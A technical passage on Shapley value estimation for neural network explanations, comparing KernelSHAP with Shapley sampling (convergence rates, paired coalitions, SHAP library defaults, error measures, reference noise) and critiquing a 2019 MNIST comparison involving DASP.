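KernelSHAP is consistent because Â and b̂ converge to their exact counterparts as n grows. Covert and Lee also found that its variance multiplied by n stayed roughly constant as they added samples. This suggests that the variance falls as 1/n, as it does for Shapley sampling, but they could not prove this rate.

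Mayer and Wüthrich supplied the proof. If v is not additive, the distribution of √n(β̂ − φ) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix

$$\mathcal{T} = \mathcal{J}^{-1}\,\mathcal{I}\,\mathcal{J}^{-1}$$

Eliminating the last coefficient leaves a regression on x, the vector of the first d − 1 entries of z with the last entry subtracted from each. The matrix 𝒥 is the average of xxᵀ over the sampling distribution, and ℐ is the same average with each coalition's xxᵀ multiplied by its squared residual. A user can estimate both from the sampled coalitions and obtain confidence intervals without further network evaluations.

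They tested the formula on the same four-feature game, v = exp(β·z) − 1, at the same sample sizes as for Shapley sampling, with 1,000 runs at each size. The standard deviations again matched the prediction closely, even at 256 draws. The match is more informative here because the theorem guarantees KernelSHAP's 1/n rate only in the limit. But a four-feature game has only 14 intermediate coalitions, so 256 draws cover each of them about 18 times on average. The result is little evidence of how well the formula works for an image, where the number of draws is only a few times the number of pixels.

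Covert and Lee estimate uncertainty without the matrices by splitting the draws into batches, computing a separate estimate from each, and scaling the covariance of these estimates down to the full sample size. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest estimated Shapley values. Each batch has to satisfy the rank condition on its own, and should do so by a wide margin, because the scaling assumes that the 1/n rate already holds within a batch. For 784 pixels, each batch needs well over 783 coalitions.

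### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Covert and Lee propose following each sampled coalition S with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that S leaves out. The kernel gives both the same weight. Because of the constraint, the two squared residuals depend on the coefficients only through the fitted value for S. With v(none) = 0, their sum is smallest when that fitted value equals

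$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl[v(S) + \bigl(v(\text{all}) - v(\bar S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the effect of adding the features in S to the baseline, and the second is the effect of removing them from the full input.

Mayer and Wüthrich use this to prove a counterpart to their result on paired orders. If no interaction involves more than two features, v(S) contains the interactions within S, and v(all) − v(S̄) contains those plus all interactions between S and the remaining features. Their average includes each interaction within S in full and half of each interaction between S and the remaining features, which equals the sum of the Shapley values of the features in S. The regression therefore fits an additive game without error and returns the exact Shapley values once the rank condition holds.

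A coalition and its complement count only once toward that condition, as {1} and {2, 3} did above. The guarantee therefore requires d − 1 pairs, or 2d evaluations with the baseline and the full input. A single feature order and its reverse give the same guarantee with the same number of evaluations. RDocumentation lists this property for the R package kernelshap, whose sampling versions match the exact ones for models with interactions of order up to two.

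The toy game has a third-order interaction, so the guarantee does not apply. The pairs {1} with {2, 3} and {2} with {1, 3} satisfy the rank condition but give 5, 4 and 0 instead of 4, 3 and 2. For large samples, pairing still reduces the expected summed squared error to a fifth of what independent draws give with the same number of sampled coalitions.

In general, the gain from pairing depends on whether a coalition and its complement have similar residuals. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the asymptotic variance, but they compare n pairs with n single coalitions, so the paired estimator uses twice as many evaluations. With the same number of evaluations, pairing can do worse, as it does in the three-feature game where it also hurt Shapley sampling. In that game, v is 1 for any single feature and −1 for any two, so each complement gives the same information as its coalition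 and half of the evaluations add nothing.

Paired sampling has looked more favorable on real datasets. Covert and Lee estimated how many samples KernelSHAP needs to reach a given squared error with and without pairing. The unpaired version needed 12.7 times as many samples as the paired version on the census data, 7.4 times as many on the bank data, 13.7 on German credit and 2.5 on a breast cancer dataset, which average to their reported ninefold speedup. Their pseudocode counts a pair as one sample, although it takes two network evaluations. If they calculated the ratios the same way, the speedup per evaluation is about half as large, and only about 1.25 times on the breast cancer data.

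### What the SHAP library does by default

The version of KernelSHAP that most people run differs from plain sampling in several ways. SHAP's documentation gives a default of 2d + 2,048 samples for d features, or 3,616 for 784 pixels, and Alibi, another explanation library, uses the same formula. This default is always more than twice the d − 1 coalitions that the fit needs. With up to 11 features, it also exceeds the number of intermediate coalitions, so the library can evaluate all of them, and the regression is exact unless feature selection interferes.

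For larger inputs, SHAP's code starts with coalitions of one feature and of all but one, and evaluates every one of them if the kernel's share of the budget for those sizes is large enough. It then repeats the check for coalitions of two features and of all but two, and so on. Once it reaches sizes with too many coalitions to enumerate, it samples the remaining coalitions at random, in complementary pairs. With 784 varying pixels and 3,616 samples, the first two sizes are allotted about 500 samples but contain 1,568 coalitions, so the code enumerates nothing. The library shapiq also enumerates some coalition sizes and samples the others. Combining enumeration and sampling requires care with the weights, and *Improving the Sampling Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) proposes a corrected weighting for designs that always include the most important coalitions.

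SHAP's code leaves features that equal the background out of the regression and assigns them zero. The background is SHAP's term for the baseline, or for a set of baselines over which it averages. With a single baseline, assigning zero is exact because these features are null players. Leaving them out also makes the regression smaller. An MNIST digit with 150 non-black pixels and an all-zeros baseline needs only 149 independent coalitions, and a budget of 3,616 is then enough to enumerate all coalitions of the two extreme sizes, 1 and 149.

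The L1 penalty affects accuracy more than any other setting. A regression with this penalty, called the lasso, minimizes the sum of squared errors plus a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which makes many coefficients exactly zero. SHAP uses the lasso to select features, then fits the selected ones again without the penalty. The second fit removes the shrinkage of the selected coefficients, but the unselected features keep a value of zero, whatever their Shapley values are.

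Since version 0.47.0, the default has been to select ten features. The attributions must still sum to v(all) − v(none), so those ten also receive the attribution of the features left out. In an additive game where each of 784 pixels contributes 1, plain KernelSHAP is exact once it has enough independent coalitions. With the default selection, ten pixels receive 78.4 each on average and the other 774 receive 0. More samples do not fix this, so the default estimator is not consistent when more than ten features matter.

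When the samples covered less than 20% of all coalitions, as they always do for an image with hundreds of varying pixels, the earlier default, "auto", chose the number of features by the Akaike information criterion, which trades goodness of fit against the number of coefficients. A comparison of KernelSHAP with another estimator therefore has to report this setting, because under either default the measured error includes the effect of feature selection as well as sampling error.

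## Counting evaluations and building the reference

The number of evaluations an estimator needs depends on the game, the reference attribution, the error measure and the target error. The reference is the game's exact Shapley values or a very accurate estimate of them. The estimator needs the smallest number of evaluations at which its average error over many runs meets the target. A single run is not enough because its error can fall below the target by chance and rise again with more samples.

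*QuadraSHAP* (2026), which describes a method for computing Shapley values by numerical integration, uses the term "observed count" for the smallest tested count whose measured error meets the tolerance. A certified count is derived from an error bound before any computation and needs no reference. For Shapley sampling, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) derives such a bound from Hoeffding's inequality. For a typical error of 0.01 per pixel on an MNIST image, this bound gives the 207,066 orders calculated earlier. Observed counts are usually far smaller because the bound must hold for the worst-case game.

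Evaluation counts also depend on which budgets the experimenter tried. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, tested an estimator that picks each coalition based on earlier results. Their budgets were powers of two, so an estimator that needs 1,100 evaluations to meet the target would be recorded as needing 2,048.

### Three error measures

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the typical error per feature, in the units of the model's output. The normalized mean squared error (NMSE) divides the summed squared error by the summed squares of the reference values:

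$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2}, \qquad \text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_i (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2}{\sum_i \phi_i^2}$$

Attributing zero to every feature gives an NMSE of 1. An NMSE of 0.01 means that the error vector is a tenth as long as the vector of Shapley values, so the relative error is 10% rather than 1%.

The Spearman rank correlation ignores the sizes and compares only the order of the features. If δᵢ is the difference between feature i's rank in the estimate and in the reference, and there are no ties,

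$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

The measures can disagree about which of two estimates is better. Here are two for the toy game:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | RMSE | NMSE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate A | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Estimate B | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1.63 | 0.276 | 1 |

A's NMSE is one eleventh of B's, but A swaps the top two features. B puts the features in the right order but wrongly assigns feature 3 an attribution of zero.

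RMSE and NMSE always rank estimates for a single prediction in the same order, but their averages over several predictions can rank them differently. Mitchell and colleagues pool the squared errors of ten predictions, so if two predictions have equal relative errors, one with Shapley values ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) uses NMSE, which removes the difference in scale.

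Null players affect the measures too. If 634 of an image's 784 pixels are null players and an estimator correctly gives them zero, the RMSE over all pixels is only 44% of the RMSE over the other 150. NMSE does not change. Spearman correlation is affected more, because the null players are all tied in the reference. If an estimate ranks the 150 pixels perfectly but gives the null players tiny random values instead of zeros, its expected correlation is about 0.69 with the usual average ranks for ties, however tiny those values are. This affects the comparison because Shapley sampling gives a null player exactly zero in every order, whereas KernelSHAP generally does so only if the program leaves that feature out of the regression.

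The method of averaging over runs can matter as much as the error measure. If nine runs have an NMSE of 0.01 and a tenth has an NMSE of 1, the mean is 0.109, the median 0.01 and the geometric mean 0.016. For their tabular datasets, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues plot medians over 100 random seeds, and Rundel and colleagues plot geometric means over seeds and games. Both make an occasional bad run less visible than the mean would.

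### From samples to network evaluations

A "sample" costs a different number of evaluations for each estimator. With a single baseline, and with v(none) and v(all) computed once, the costs are:

| One sample is | Evaluations for n samples | 100 samples, 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| a feature order | n(d − 1) + 2 | 78,302 |
| an order and its reverse | 2n(d − 1) + 2 | 156,602 |
| a separate marginal contribution for each feature | 2dn | 156,800 |
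| a coalition | n + 2 | 102 |
| a coalition and its complement | 2n + 2 | 202 |

A plot that compares 100 orders with 100 coalitions gives Shapley sampling 768 times as many network evaluations as KernelSHAP, and 100 coalitions are too few to determine KernelSHAP's coefficients. With as many evaluations as 100 orders require, KernelSHAP can use 78,300 coalitions.

Many papers count d + 1 evaluations for every order. Mitchell and colleagues do so for ResNet50, an image classifier, with the image divided into 256 tiles. Their 100 orders took 100 × 257 = 25,700 evaluations and about 40 seconds on a GPU. Reusing the two endpoints would have saved only 198 of those evaluations. Reuse saves a larger share with four features, because each order after the first needs three new evaluations instead of five.

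The horizontal axis of their error plots counts marginal contributions. This count is close to the number of evaluations of v if the program reuses each value along an order, and about half that number if it doesn't. Okhrati and Lipani (2020) faced a similar problem in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* with two samplers that have different settings, and chose the settings so that both drew equivalent numbers of samples.

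Averaging over B background inputs multiplies every evaluation count in the table by B. In the tabular experiments of Mitchell and colleagues, each value of v is the mean of 100 predictions, so a single ordering of the 107 features in the census data takes 108 values of v, or 10,800 model predictions. SHAP's sample setting also counts coalitions, so its default of 3,616 for 784 pixels means about 361,600 forward passes with 100 background inputs. The factor B cancels when comparing two estimators that use the same background, but not when comparing counts from two papers.

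Some estimators also use evaluations before they start sampling. ShapleyOG first evaluates the baseline, the full input, each feature alone and each set missing one feature, which takes 224 evaluations for 111 features. Rundel and colleagues include these in the budget. If they left them out, a budget of 256 would be reported as 32.

Running time includes more than network evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues drew 100 random orders in a thousandth of a second, which is negligible next to 40 seconds of forward passes. But KernelSHAP also has to solve a regression, which Chen, Seshadri and colleagues say takes time proportional to md² for m evaluations and d features. A forward pass through a fully connected network takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so with 784 pixels the regression takes about as long as the forward passes when the network has around 784² ≈ 615,000 weights. For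 a much larger network, the regression adds little to the running time. Rundel and colleagues therefore also report total time, assuming each evaluation takes between 0.01 and 10 seconds.

### Where the reference comes from

Full enumeration evaluates v on all 2ᵈ coalitions and works for any model. Okhrati and Lipani used exact Shapley values for 50 test inputs. With 14 features and 100 background inputs, explaining each prediction exactly takes about 1.6 million forward passes.

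For ensembles of decision trees, exact algorithms avoid the enumeration. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues trained boosted trees on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images with 3,072 input values each, which gave them exact references for games far too large to enumerate. However, the model is no longer a neural network, and the trees' maximum depth of ten limits interactions to ten features.

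The reference must also belong to the same game as the estimates. Tree SHAP, the exact algorithm in the SHAP library, has one version that fills in missing features from a background dataset, as KernelSHAP does, and another that uses statistics stored in the trees during training. If the second version were the reference, KernelSHAP's estimates would differ from it however many evaluations were used. The reference and the estimates must also explain the same model output. Mitchell and colleagues explain log-odds rather than probabilities because their exact algorithm needs an output that is a sum over trees.

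Even when an algorithm is exact, we should check that its values sum to v(all) − v(none). Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP* runs this check on a census income model. For 498 of 500 predictions, the sum was off by 0.5, which the tutorial traces to an initial output value that the SHAP library adds to the expected prediction. Such an offset doesn't change the attributions. For the other two predictions, the sum was off by 0.84 and 0.58, so their attributions may be wrong.

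Neither enumeration nor tree algorithms can compute exact Shapley values for a network that reads 784 pixels. A comparison on such a network, like the 2019 one on MNIST, must therefore use a long run of an estimator as its reference. Covert and Lee did the same for their tabular models.

### Noise in the reference

A long run still has some error. Suppose the reference is unbiased, with variance τ² for a given feature, and independent of the estimate. The expected squared difference between the two is then

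$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_i - \tilde\phi_i)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2\bigr] + \tau^2$$

where φ̃ᵢ is the reference value. Every estimator's score rises by the same τ², so their order stays the same on average, but no estimator can score below τ² and the differences between good ones look smaller than they are. Observed counts rise too. If τ² is half of the target squared error, an estimator whose variance falls as 1/m needs twice the budget to meet the target. The ratio between two such estimators' counts is unaffected.

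The effect is less benign if the reference contains the samples under test. This happens when someone runs Shapley sampling for N orders, takes the final average as the reference, and scores the average of the first n orders against it. Let R be the average of the other N − n orders. The reference is a weighted mean of the estimate and R, so

$$\hat\phi_i - \tilde\phi_i = \Bigl(1 - \frac{n}{N}\Bigr)(\hat\phi_i - R)$$

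The estimate and R are independent, with variances σ²/n and σ²/(N − n). The variance of the difference is therefore

$$\Bigl(\frac{N-n}{N}\Bigr)^2\Bigl(\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N-n}\Bigr) = \sigma^2\Bigl(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\Bigr)$$

The true value is σ²/n. The score understates it by σ²/N and reaches zero at n = N, where the estimate is the reference.

The two effects add up when sampling is compared with KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's coalitions are independent of the reference, so its score is too high by σ²/N, while the score for sampling is too low by the same amount. If N = 1,000 and both estimators have a true squared error of σ²/500, sampling scores σ²/1,000 and KernelSHAP scores 3σ²/1,000. KernelSHAP then seems to have three times the squared error of sampling, although the two are equally accurate. If the reference has a hundred times as many orders as the run being scored,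 the discrepancy shrinks to 2%. Drawing fresh orders for the reference removes the bias toward sampling.

Mitchell and colleagues had no exact values for ResNet50, so they ran each sampler 25 times and used the mean of those runs as the reference. By the same formula, with n = 1 and N = 25, a plain average of the squared differences is 4% too low, which dividing by 24 instead of 25 corrects. This design is reasonable because all of their samplers are unbiased. It would not work for a biased estimator, because the mean of its runs has the same bias. For example, if KernelSHAP selected the same ten features every time and gave them the same values, its measured error would be zero even if those values were wrong.

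Averaging attributions before measuring their error can make the evaluation count too low. Alibi's tutorial describes its plot as showing KernelSHAP's error at 50 to 10,000 samples, with a line at 1% of the most important feature's effect. But its code runs KernelSHAP five times at each setting and averages the five attributions before comparing them with the reference. The error plotted at 1,000 samples therefore comes from 5,000 samples in total, and a reader who uses the sample count where the curve crosses the line will underestimate the number needed by up to a factor of five.

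### The budget rule

When the error is proportional to 1/√m, one measurement is enough to predict the budget for any other target. If the RMSE is e₁ at a budget of m₁, the budget for an error of e₂ is

$$m_2 = m_1\Bigl(\frac{e_1}{e_2}\Bigr)^2$$

If the error is 0.02 at 5,000 evaluations, reducing it to 0.005 takes about 80,000, since cutting the error to a quarter takes 16 times as many evaluations. Squared measures such as NMSE are proportional to 1/m, so cutting the NMSE to a quarter takes only four times as many.

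The rule also converts a difference in error into a difference in required budget. An estimator with twice the RMSE of another at the same budget needs four times the budget to match it, whatever the target. Covert and Lee obtained their ratios this way, by dividing the estimators' variances at 2,048 samples rather than running every estimator to a common target. On the German credit data, the ratio between unbiased KernelSHAP and paired KernelSHAP was 17,437, so the unbiased version would need about 36 million samples to match 2,048 samples of the paired one. But the dataset has 20 features and its games have about a million coalitions, so enumerating them all would give exact values with 3% of that budget. A ratio this large measures relative variance, but nobody would use the budget it implies.

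If a program never repeats a coalition, its error falls faster than 1/√m as the budget approaches the total number of coalitions, and reaches zero when it has evaluated them all. The error can also reach zero much earlier. Mayer and Wüthrich show that paired orders give exact values after 2d evaluations if no interaction involves more than two features, whereas an error that followed the 1/√m rule would keep falling without reaching zero.

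For KernelSHAP, the rule is unreliable near the minimum number of coalitions. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues prove that, to keep the Euclidean error below ε with probability above 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2} + d\,\log d\,\log\frac{d}{\delta}\right)$$

coalitions, where γ depends on the game's residuals. The first term gives the 1/√m rate. The second does not depend on ε at all, and can be read as the number of coalitions needed before the regression becomes stable. The constants are unspecified, so the formula does not give an actual count, but it does suggest caution about a measurement at, say, 1,000 coalitions for 784 pixels. The error there may be well above the eventual 1/√m line, and extrapolating from it would predict too large a budget.

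Bias leads to the opposite mistake. If 0.015 of the error of 0.02 at 5,000 evaluations is bias, say from feature selection, the sampling error is about 0.013, because their squares add. At 80,000 evaluations the sampling error has fallen to 0.003, but the total is still 0.015, three times the predicted 0.005. A noisy reference puts a similar floor on the error. The simplest safeguard is to measure the error at several budgets and check whether it halves each time the budget quadruples.

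### Stopping without a reference

Someone explaining a single prediction usually has no reference, and can only judge the estimate from the samples themselves. Covert and Lee's stopping test, which requires the largest standard deviation to fall below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates, also yields a forecast. If the largest standard deviation after n samples is s and the gap is g, the budget rule gives an expected total of

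$$\hat N = n\Bigl(\frac{s}{t\,g}\Bigr)^2$$

If s = 0.02 and g = 0.5 after 5,000 samples, then s is 4% of the gap and the forecast for t = 0.01 is 80,000 samples. Covert and Lee compared such forecasts with the number of samples their estimators eventually needed. The forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate with more samples.

The test compares the standard deviation with the gap between the largest and smallest values, so one dominant feature can make it pass while the estimates for the rest are still mostly noise. If the values range from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.01 passes, even though it is twice as large as the value of a pixel at 0.005. If all features have the same Shapley value, the estimated gap is only noise and shrinks along with the standard deviation, so the test may never pass.

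Chen, Seshadri and colleagues propose another heuristic because their own bounds contain quantities that a user cannot compute efficiently. They compare a small run of m₀ samples with a reference run of m samples, where m is much larger than m₀. The formulas for a noisy reference show how much larger m should be. With m = 50m₀, the measured squared error is about 2% too high if the runs are independent and about 2% too low if the large run includes the small one.

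The budget rule then gives the error of the large run, which is the error worth reporting. Suppose a user splits 100,000 coalitions into 50 blocks of 2,000 and fits each block separately, and the blocks differ from the fit to all 100,000 by an RMSE of 0.05. The error of the full fit should be about 0.05/√50, or 0.007. This assumes that 2,000 coalitions are enough for the 1/√m rate to hold, which is doubtful for 784 pixels.

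Neither check detects bias. Okhrati and Lipani treat a falling standard deviation as confirmation that their samplers converge, but it only shows that runs agree with one another. KernelSHAP runs that all keep the same ten features would agree closely and pass both checks. Running the same code on a linear model with hundreds of features, where the Shapley values are known in advance, would reveal this bias.

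## The 2019 comparison on three neural networks

The claim that KernelSHAP's linearity assumption hurts it on complex models comes from an experiment that Ancona and colleagues ran to evaluate their own method, which approximates Shapley values in deep networks without sampling. They wanted to show that existing estimators need many more network evaluations to match it. They trained three networks, explained 50 or 100 predictions from each, and ran Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP alongside their own method and several faster ones. They devoted only two sentences to how KernelSHAP compares with plain sampling.

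### Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation

Their method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), relies on the fact that the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its expected marginal contribution to a random coalition of size k, averaged over all sizes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S_k \cup \{i\})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S_k)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

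Here Sₖ is a random coalition of k features that does not include i. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings had used the same idea in 2008 for weighted voting games. A sampler estimates the two expected values by running the network on many random coalitions. DASP approximates each in a single pass, in which every unit has a mean and a variance instead of one number.

The first layer is the easy part. Each of its units adds up weighted inputs, and with a zero baseline only the features that are present contribute. Suppose the coalition consists of k features drawn at random from p candidates, whose weighted inputs have mean a and variance s². The sum then has mean ka and variance

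$$k\,s^2\,\frac{p-k}{p-1}$$

and under mild conditions it is approximately normal. For the later layers, Ancona and colleagues use formulas that Gast and Roth published in 2018 for tracking uncertainty through a network. A linear layer multiplies the means by its weights and the variances by the squared weights. For ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the formulas give the mean and variance of a normal variable after that replacement.

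The normal approximation introduces an error. For example, suppose a ReLU unit computes the part 2z₁ + z₂ of the toy game. This sum is never negative, so ReLU changes nothing and feature 1 always contributes exactly 2. Without feature 1, a coalition of size one contains either feature 2 or feature 3, so the sum is 1 or 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation has 16% of its probability below zero. ReLU replaces those negative values with zero, which raises the mean to 0.54. When feature 1 joins, the mean is 2.5 and almost none of the distribution lies below zero, so DASP estimates the contribution as 1.96 instead of 2.

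More computation does not remove this error. The formulas also treat the units of a layer as independent, although they all depend on the same coalition, and treat the output of max pooling as normally distributed, which it is not. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that DASP, unlike the two samplers, is not guaranteed to reach the exact Shapley values. However, its estimates have no sampling noise. More generally, Chen and colleagues write that methods built for one type of model are much faster, while model-agnostic methods are more flexible but their estimates vary randomly.

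Testing all d coalition sizes for each of d features takes on the order of d² evaluations. Ancona and colleagues therefore use only K equally spaced sizes, which reduces this to the order of K·d. For 784 pixels and K = 4, a PyTorch port of the method, also called *Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation*, would use sizes 98, 294, 490 and 686. For each pixel and size, it runs the network once without the pixel and once with it, for a total of 6,272 passes.

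Each of these passes takes about twice as many operations as an ordinary one because it carries both a mean and a variance. Ancona and colleagues therefore double DASP's evaluation count in their plots, but it is unclear which count they double. They write that DASP needs d evaluations per feature when it tests all d sizes, or one per size, whereas their algorithm makes two passes per size. If they doubled the lower count, the plots show DASP with K = 4 at 8 evaluations per feature, although its computation equals about 16 ordinary evaluations. This undercount would not affect the comparison between KernelSHAP and sampling.

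### The three tests

| | Parkinson's | DNA | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 18 | 200 | 784 |
| Network | fully connected | two convolutional layers, average pooling, one dense layer | LeNet-5: two convolutional layers with max pooling, three dense layers |
| Predictions explained | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Reference | exact | Shapley sampling | Shapley sampling |

The Parkinson's network predicts a disease rating between 0 and 176 from a person's age, sex and 16 voice measurements. The DNA network detects short patterns such as GATAA in DNA sequences, some of which are synthetic. An earlier paper had proposed this task as a benchmark for attribution methods.

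Ancona and colleagues scored every method by RMSE and by Spearman rank correlation. They plotted both against the number of network evaluations per input feature, on a logarithmic axis marked from 1 to 1,000. For MNIST, this range corresponds to 784 to 784,000 evaluations per image. With b evaluations per feature, Shapley sampling can average about b complete feature orders, and KernelSHAP can use about b coalitions per coefficient. At 10 evaluations per pixel, sampling averages ten orders and KernelSHAP fits 784 coefficients to 7,838 coalitions.

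Ancona and colleagues computed the reference attributions for the two larger networks by running Shapley sampling "until convergence", but did not state their criterion for convergence. For DNA, this took about 800,000 iterations on each of the 50 sequences and about 45 minutes. For MNIST, they report about 4 hours "for 6M evaluations", which could mean 6 million for each image or for all 50 together.

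Six million evaluations per image would allow about 7,660 orders, but six million in total would allow only 120,000 evaluations per image, or 153 orders. That is less than a sixth of the budget at the right end of the plot. In that case, an estimator run with the larger budget would have been more thorough than the reference used to score it.

The running times suggest that the six million figure is per image. If a DNA iteration is one network evaluation, the DNA reference took 40 million evaluations in 45 minutes, or about 15,000 per second. Six million evaluations for each of 50 images in 4 hours is a similar speed, about 21,000 per second. Six million in total would mean only about 420 per second, which is surprisingly slow for a network as small as LeNet-5. If the figure is per image, the reference used nearly eight times as many evaluations as the longest run on the axis, so its noise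 should matter only toward the right end.

### What they found

On the Parkinson's data, DASP came closer to the exact Shapley values than the other biased methods (Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT), even with K much smaller than 18. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are very fast because they compute attributions from one or a few backward passes through the network. The samplers came closer than DASP only after significantly more evaluations.

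The DNA results were similar. Only DASP and the samplers beat the best backward-pass method, a combination of DeepLIFT rules that DeepLIFT's creators had recommended for this task. KernelSHAP needed significantly more evaluations than DASP to reach the same rank correlation. On MNIST, both samplers also needed many more evaluations than DASP to match its accuracy, and KernelSHAP did worse than Shapley sampling.

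Ancona and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no error values in the text. They also do not say at which budgets KernelSHAP fell behind on MNIST, or by how much. This makes the finding hard to interpret, since a gap at two evaluations per pixel could have a different cause from a gap at five hundred.

### The explanation they offered

"We speculate this happens because of the linearity assumption of KernelSHAP", they write, "affecting more the more complex models". They do not define this assumption, but they presumably mean the additive game that KernelSHAP fits to the sampled coalitions, since KernelSHAP does not require the network to be linear.

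The claim can only be about speed, because Ancona and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that KernelSHAP without a regularizer is guaranteed to converge to the exact Shapley values. They left it out of their comparison of MNIST attribution maps because it converges to the same result as sampling. If the linear fit causes a problem, it must be that KernelSHAP needs more evaluations to approach those values. Whether it does depends on how the residuals of the fit affect the error.

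The second half of the sentence makes a stronger claim, that the problem gets worse as models get more complex. Testing this would require comparing the two samplers on several networks of known complexity. The text compares them directly only on MNIST. For the Parkinson's data, where the exact reference would have made the comparison cleanest, it reports only that the sampling methods needed significantly more evaluations than DASP.

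### Other possible causes of the MNIST result

None of the tests varied linearity alone. The Parkinson's network and LeNet-5 differ in number of features (18 versus 784), architecture, task (predicting a rating versus recognizing a digit), and reference attribution (exact versus sampled). Any of these differences could alter the ranking of the two samplers. The comparison also used only one trained network per dataset, so it can't separate the effects of LeNet-5 from those of the MNIST images.

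Ancona and colleagues do not measure complexity either, although they could have checked it roughly using their experiment. Occlusion is exact when the game is additive, so its error against the reference indicates interactions. Dividing that error by the size of the Shapley values would have allowed a crude comparison of the three networks. A large error would show that a game is not additive, but a small one would not prove that it is, since interactions can cancel in Occlusion's result.

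The number of coalitions is another possible cause. At one evaluation per pixel, KernelSHAP has 782 coalitions, one too few to determine its coefficients. Slightly larger budgets determine them, but poorly. In a textbook regression with p free coefficients, normally distributed inputs and independent noise, the expected squared error from n observations is

$$\frac{n}{n-p-1}$$

times what the 1/n rule predicts. With p = 783, this factor is about 11 at 1.1 evaluations per pixel, 2 at two evaluations and 1.1 at ten. KernelSHAP's coalitions and residuals do not satisfy these assumptions, so the numbers are only a guide. Shapley sampling has no such penalty. KernelSHAP could therefore look worse at the left end of the plot even if the two methods were equally accurate with larger budgets. This is unlikely to explain a gap across the whole range, since budgets between one and two evaluations per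 pixel take up only a tenth of the logarithmic axis.

Black pixels could affect the comparison at every budget. If black has the value zero, these pixels are null players. Shapley sampling makes no error on them, but KernelSHAP gives them noisy values unless the program removes them first. Suppose an image has 150 non-black pixels and KernelSHAP's expected squared error is the same for every pixel. The 634 black pixels would then contribute about 80% of its summed squared error. Removing them would eliminate that part and leave a regression with only 150 coefficients.

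The SHAP library removes such pixels, but Ancona and colleagues do not say in the main text whether they used it or wrote their own version of KernelSHAP. Ancona's repository *Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation* contains a Keras implementation of DASP and example notebooks, but its description does not mention KernelSHAP. The MNIST result is more surprising if the program removed the black pixels, because KernelSHAP then had a far smaller problem to solve and still did worse, even though sampling may have spent most of its evaluations on pixels that never change the output. If the black pixels stayed in the regression, they could account for much of the gap.

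There is less doubt about the sampling method. In their conference talk, Ancona and colleagues attribute it to Castro, Gómez and Tejada, whose algorithm averages over complete orders. If Ancona and colleagues instead sampled each pixel separately, which takes about twice as many network evaluations, complete orders would have given sampling a larger lead over KernelSHAP. This uncertainty therefore does not weaken the finding.

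Ancona and colleagues ran KernelSHAP without a regularizer. This was sensible for comparing estimators, but their result does not show how the software performs with its default settings. At small budgets, the default feature selection may well reduce the error, because it sets hundreds of noisy coefficients to zero.

The plots show the mean and standard deviation of each method's error over at least 50 inputs. Some predictions are harder to explain than others, which increases the standard deviation, so the two samplers' bands could overlap even if one sampler performed better. Subtracting one sampler's error from the other's on each input would show how consistently KernelSHAP did worse.

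## How the linear fit in KernelSHAP affects its error

Ancona and colleagues blamed KernelSHAP's poor MNIST result on a "linearity assumption". They presumably meant the additive game that KernelSHAP fits, but the literature on the method also uses "linearity" in three other senses. Most of these refer to things that cannot cause a difference between KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling.

### Four meanings of linearity

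Lundberg and Lee define the explanation that KernelSHAP produces, the additive game, as "a linear function of binary variables", where each variable indicates whether a feature is present.

Lundberg and Lee also mention linearity of the network itself as an optional assumption for computing v(S). They define v(S) as the expected output given the features in S, so computing it requires averaging the network's output over many inputs. If the features are independent and the network is linear, a single run on the average of those inputs gives the same number. This shortcut can fail for a nonlinear network. For example, if f(x) = x² and x is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the average output is 1, but the output at the average input is 0.

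This shortcut would change the game whose Shapley values both estimators approximate, so it cannot explain why one needs more evaluations than the other. The 2019 test had no average to replace, because every method used a zero baseline. The shortcut is easy to confuse with the linear fit because Lundberg and Lee refer to it in the passage that introduces KernelSHAP. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, writes that their model-agnostic approximations assume feature independence and model linearity, but does not mention that both assumptions are optional.

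The L1 penalty adds the assumption that only a few features matter. Lundberg and Lee's theorem requires a regression without a penalty, but the accuracy plots in the same paper come from a bias-corrected lasso. Ancona and colleagues used no penalty.

Linearity is one of the defining properties of Shapley values, and it holds even when the network is nonlinear. We can therefore split a game into an additive part and a remainder, study them separately and add the results.

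Of the four, only the additive fit could have put KernelSHAP behind sampling in the 2019 test.

### From all coalitions to a sample

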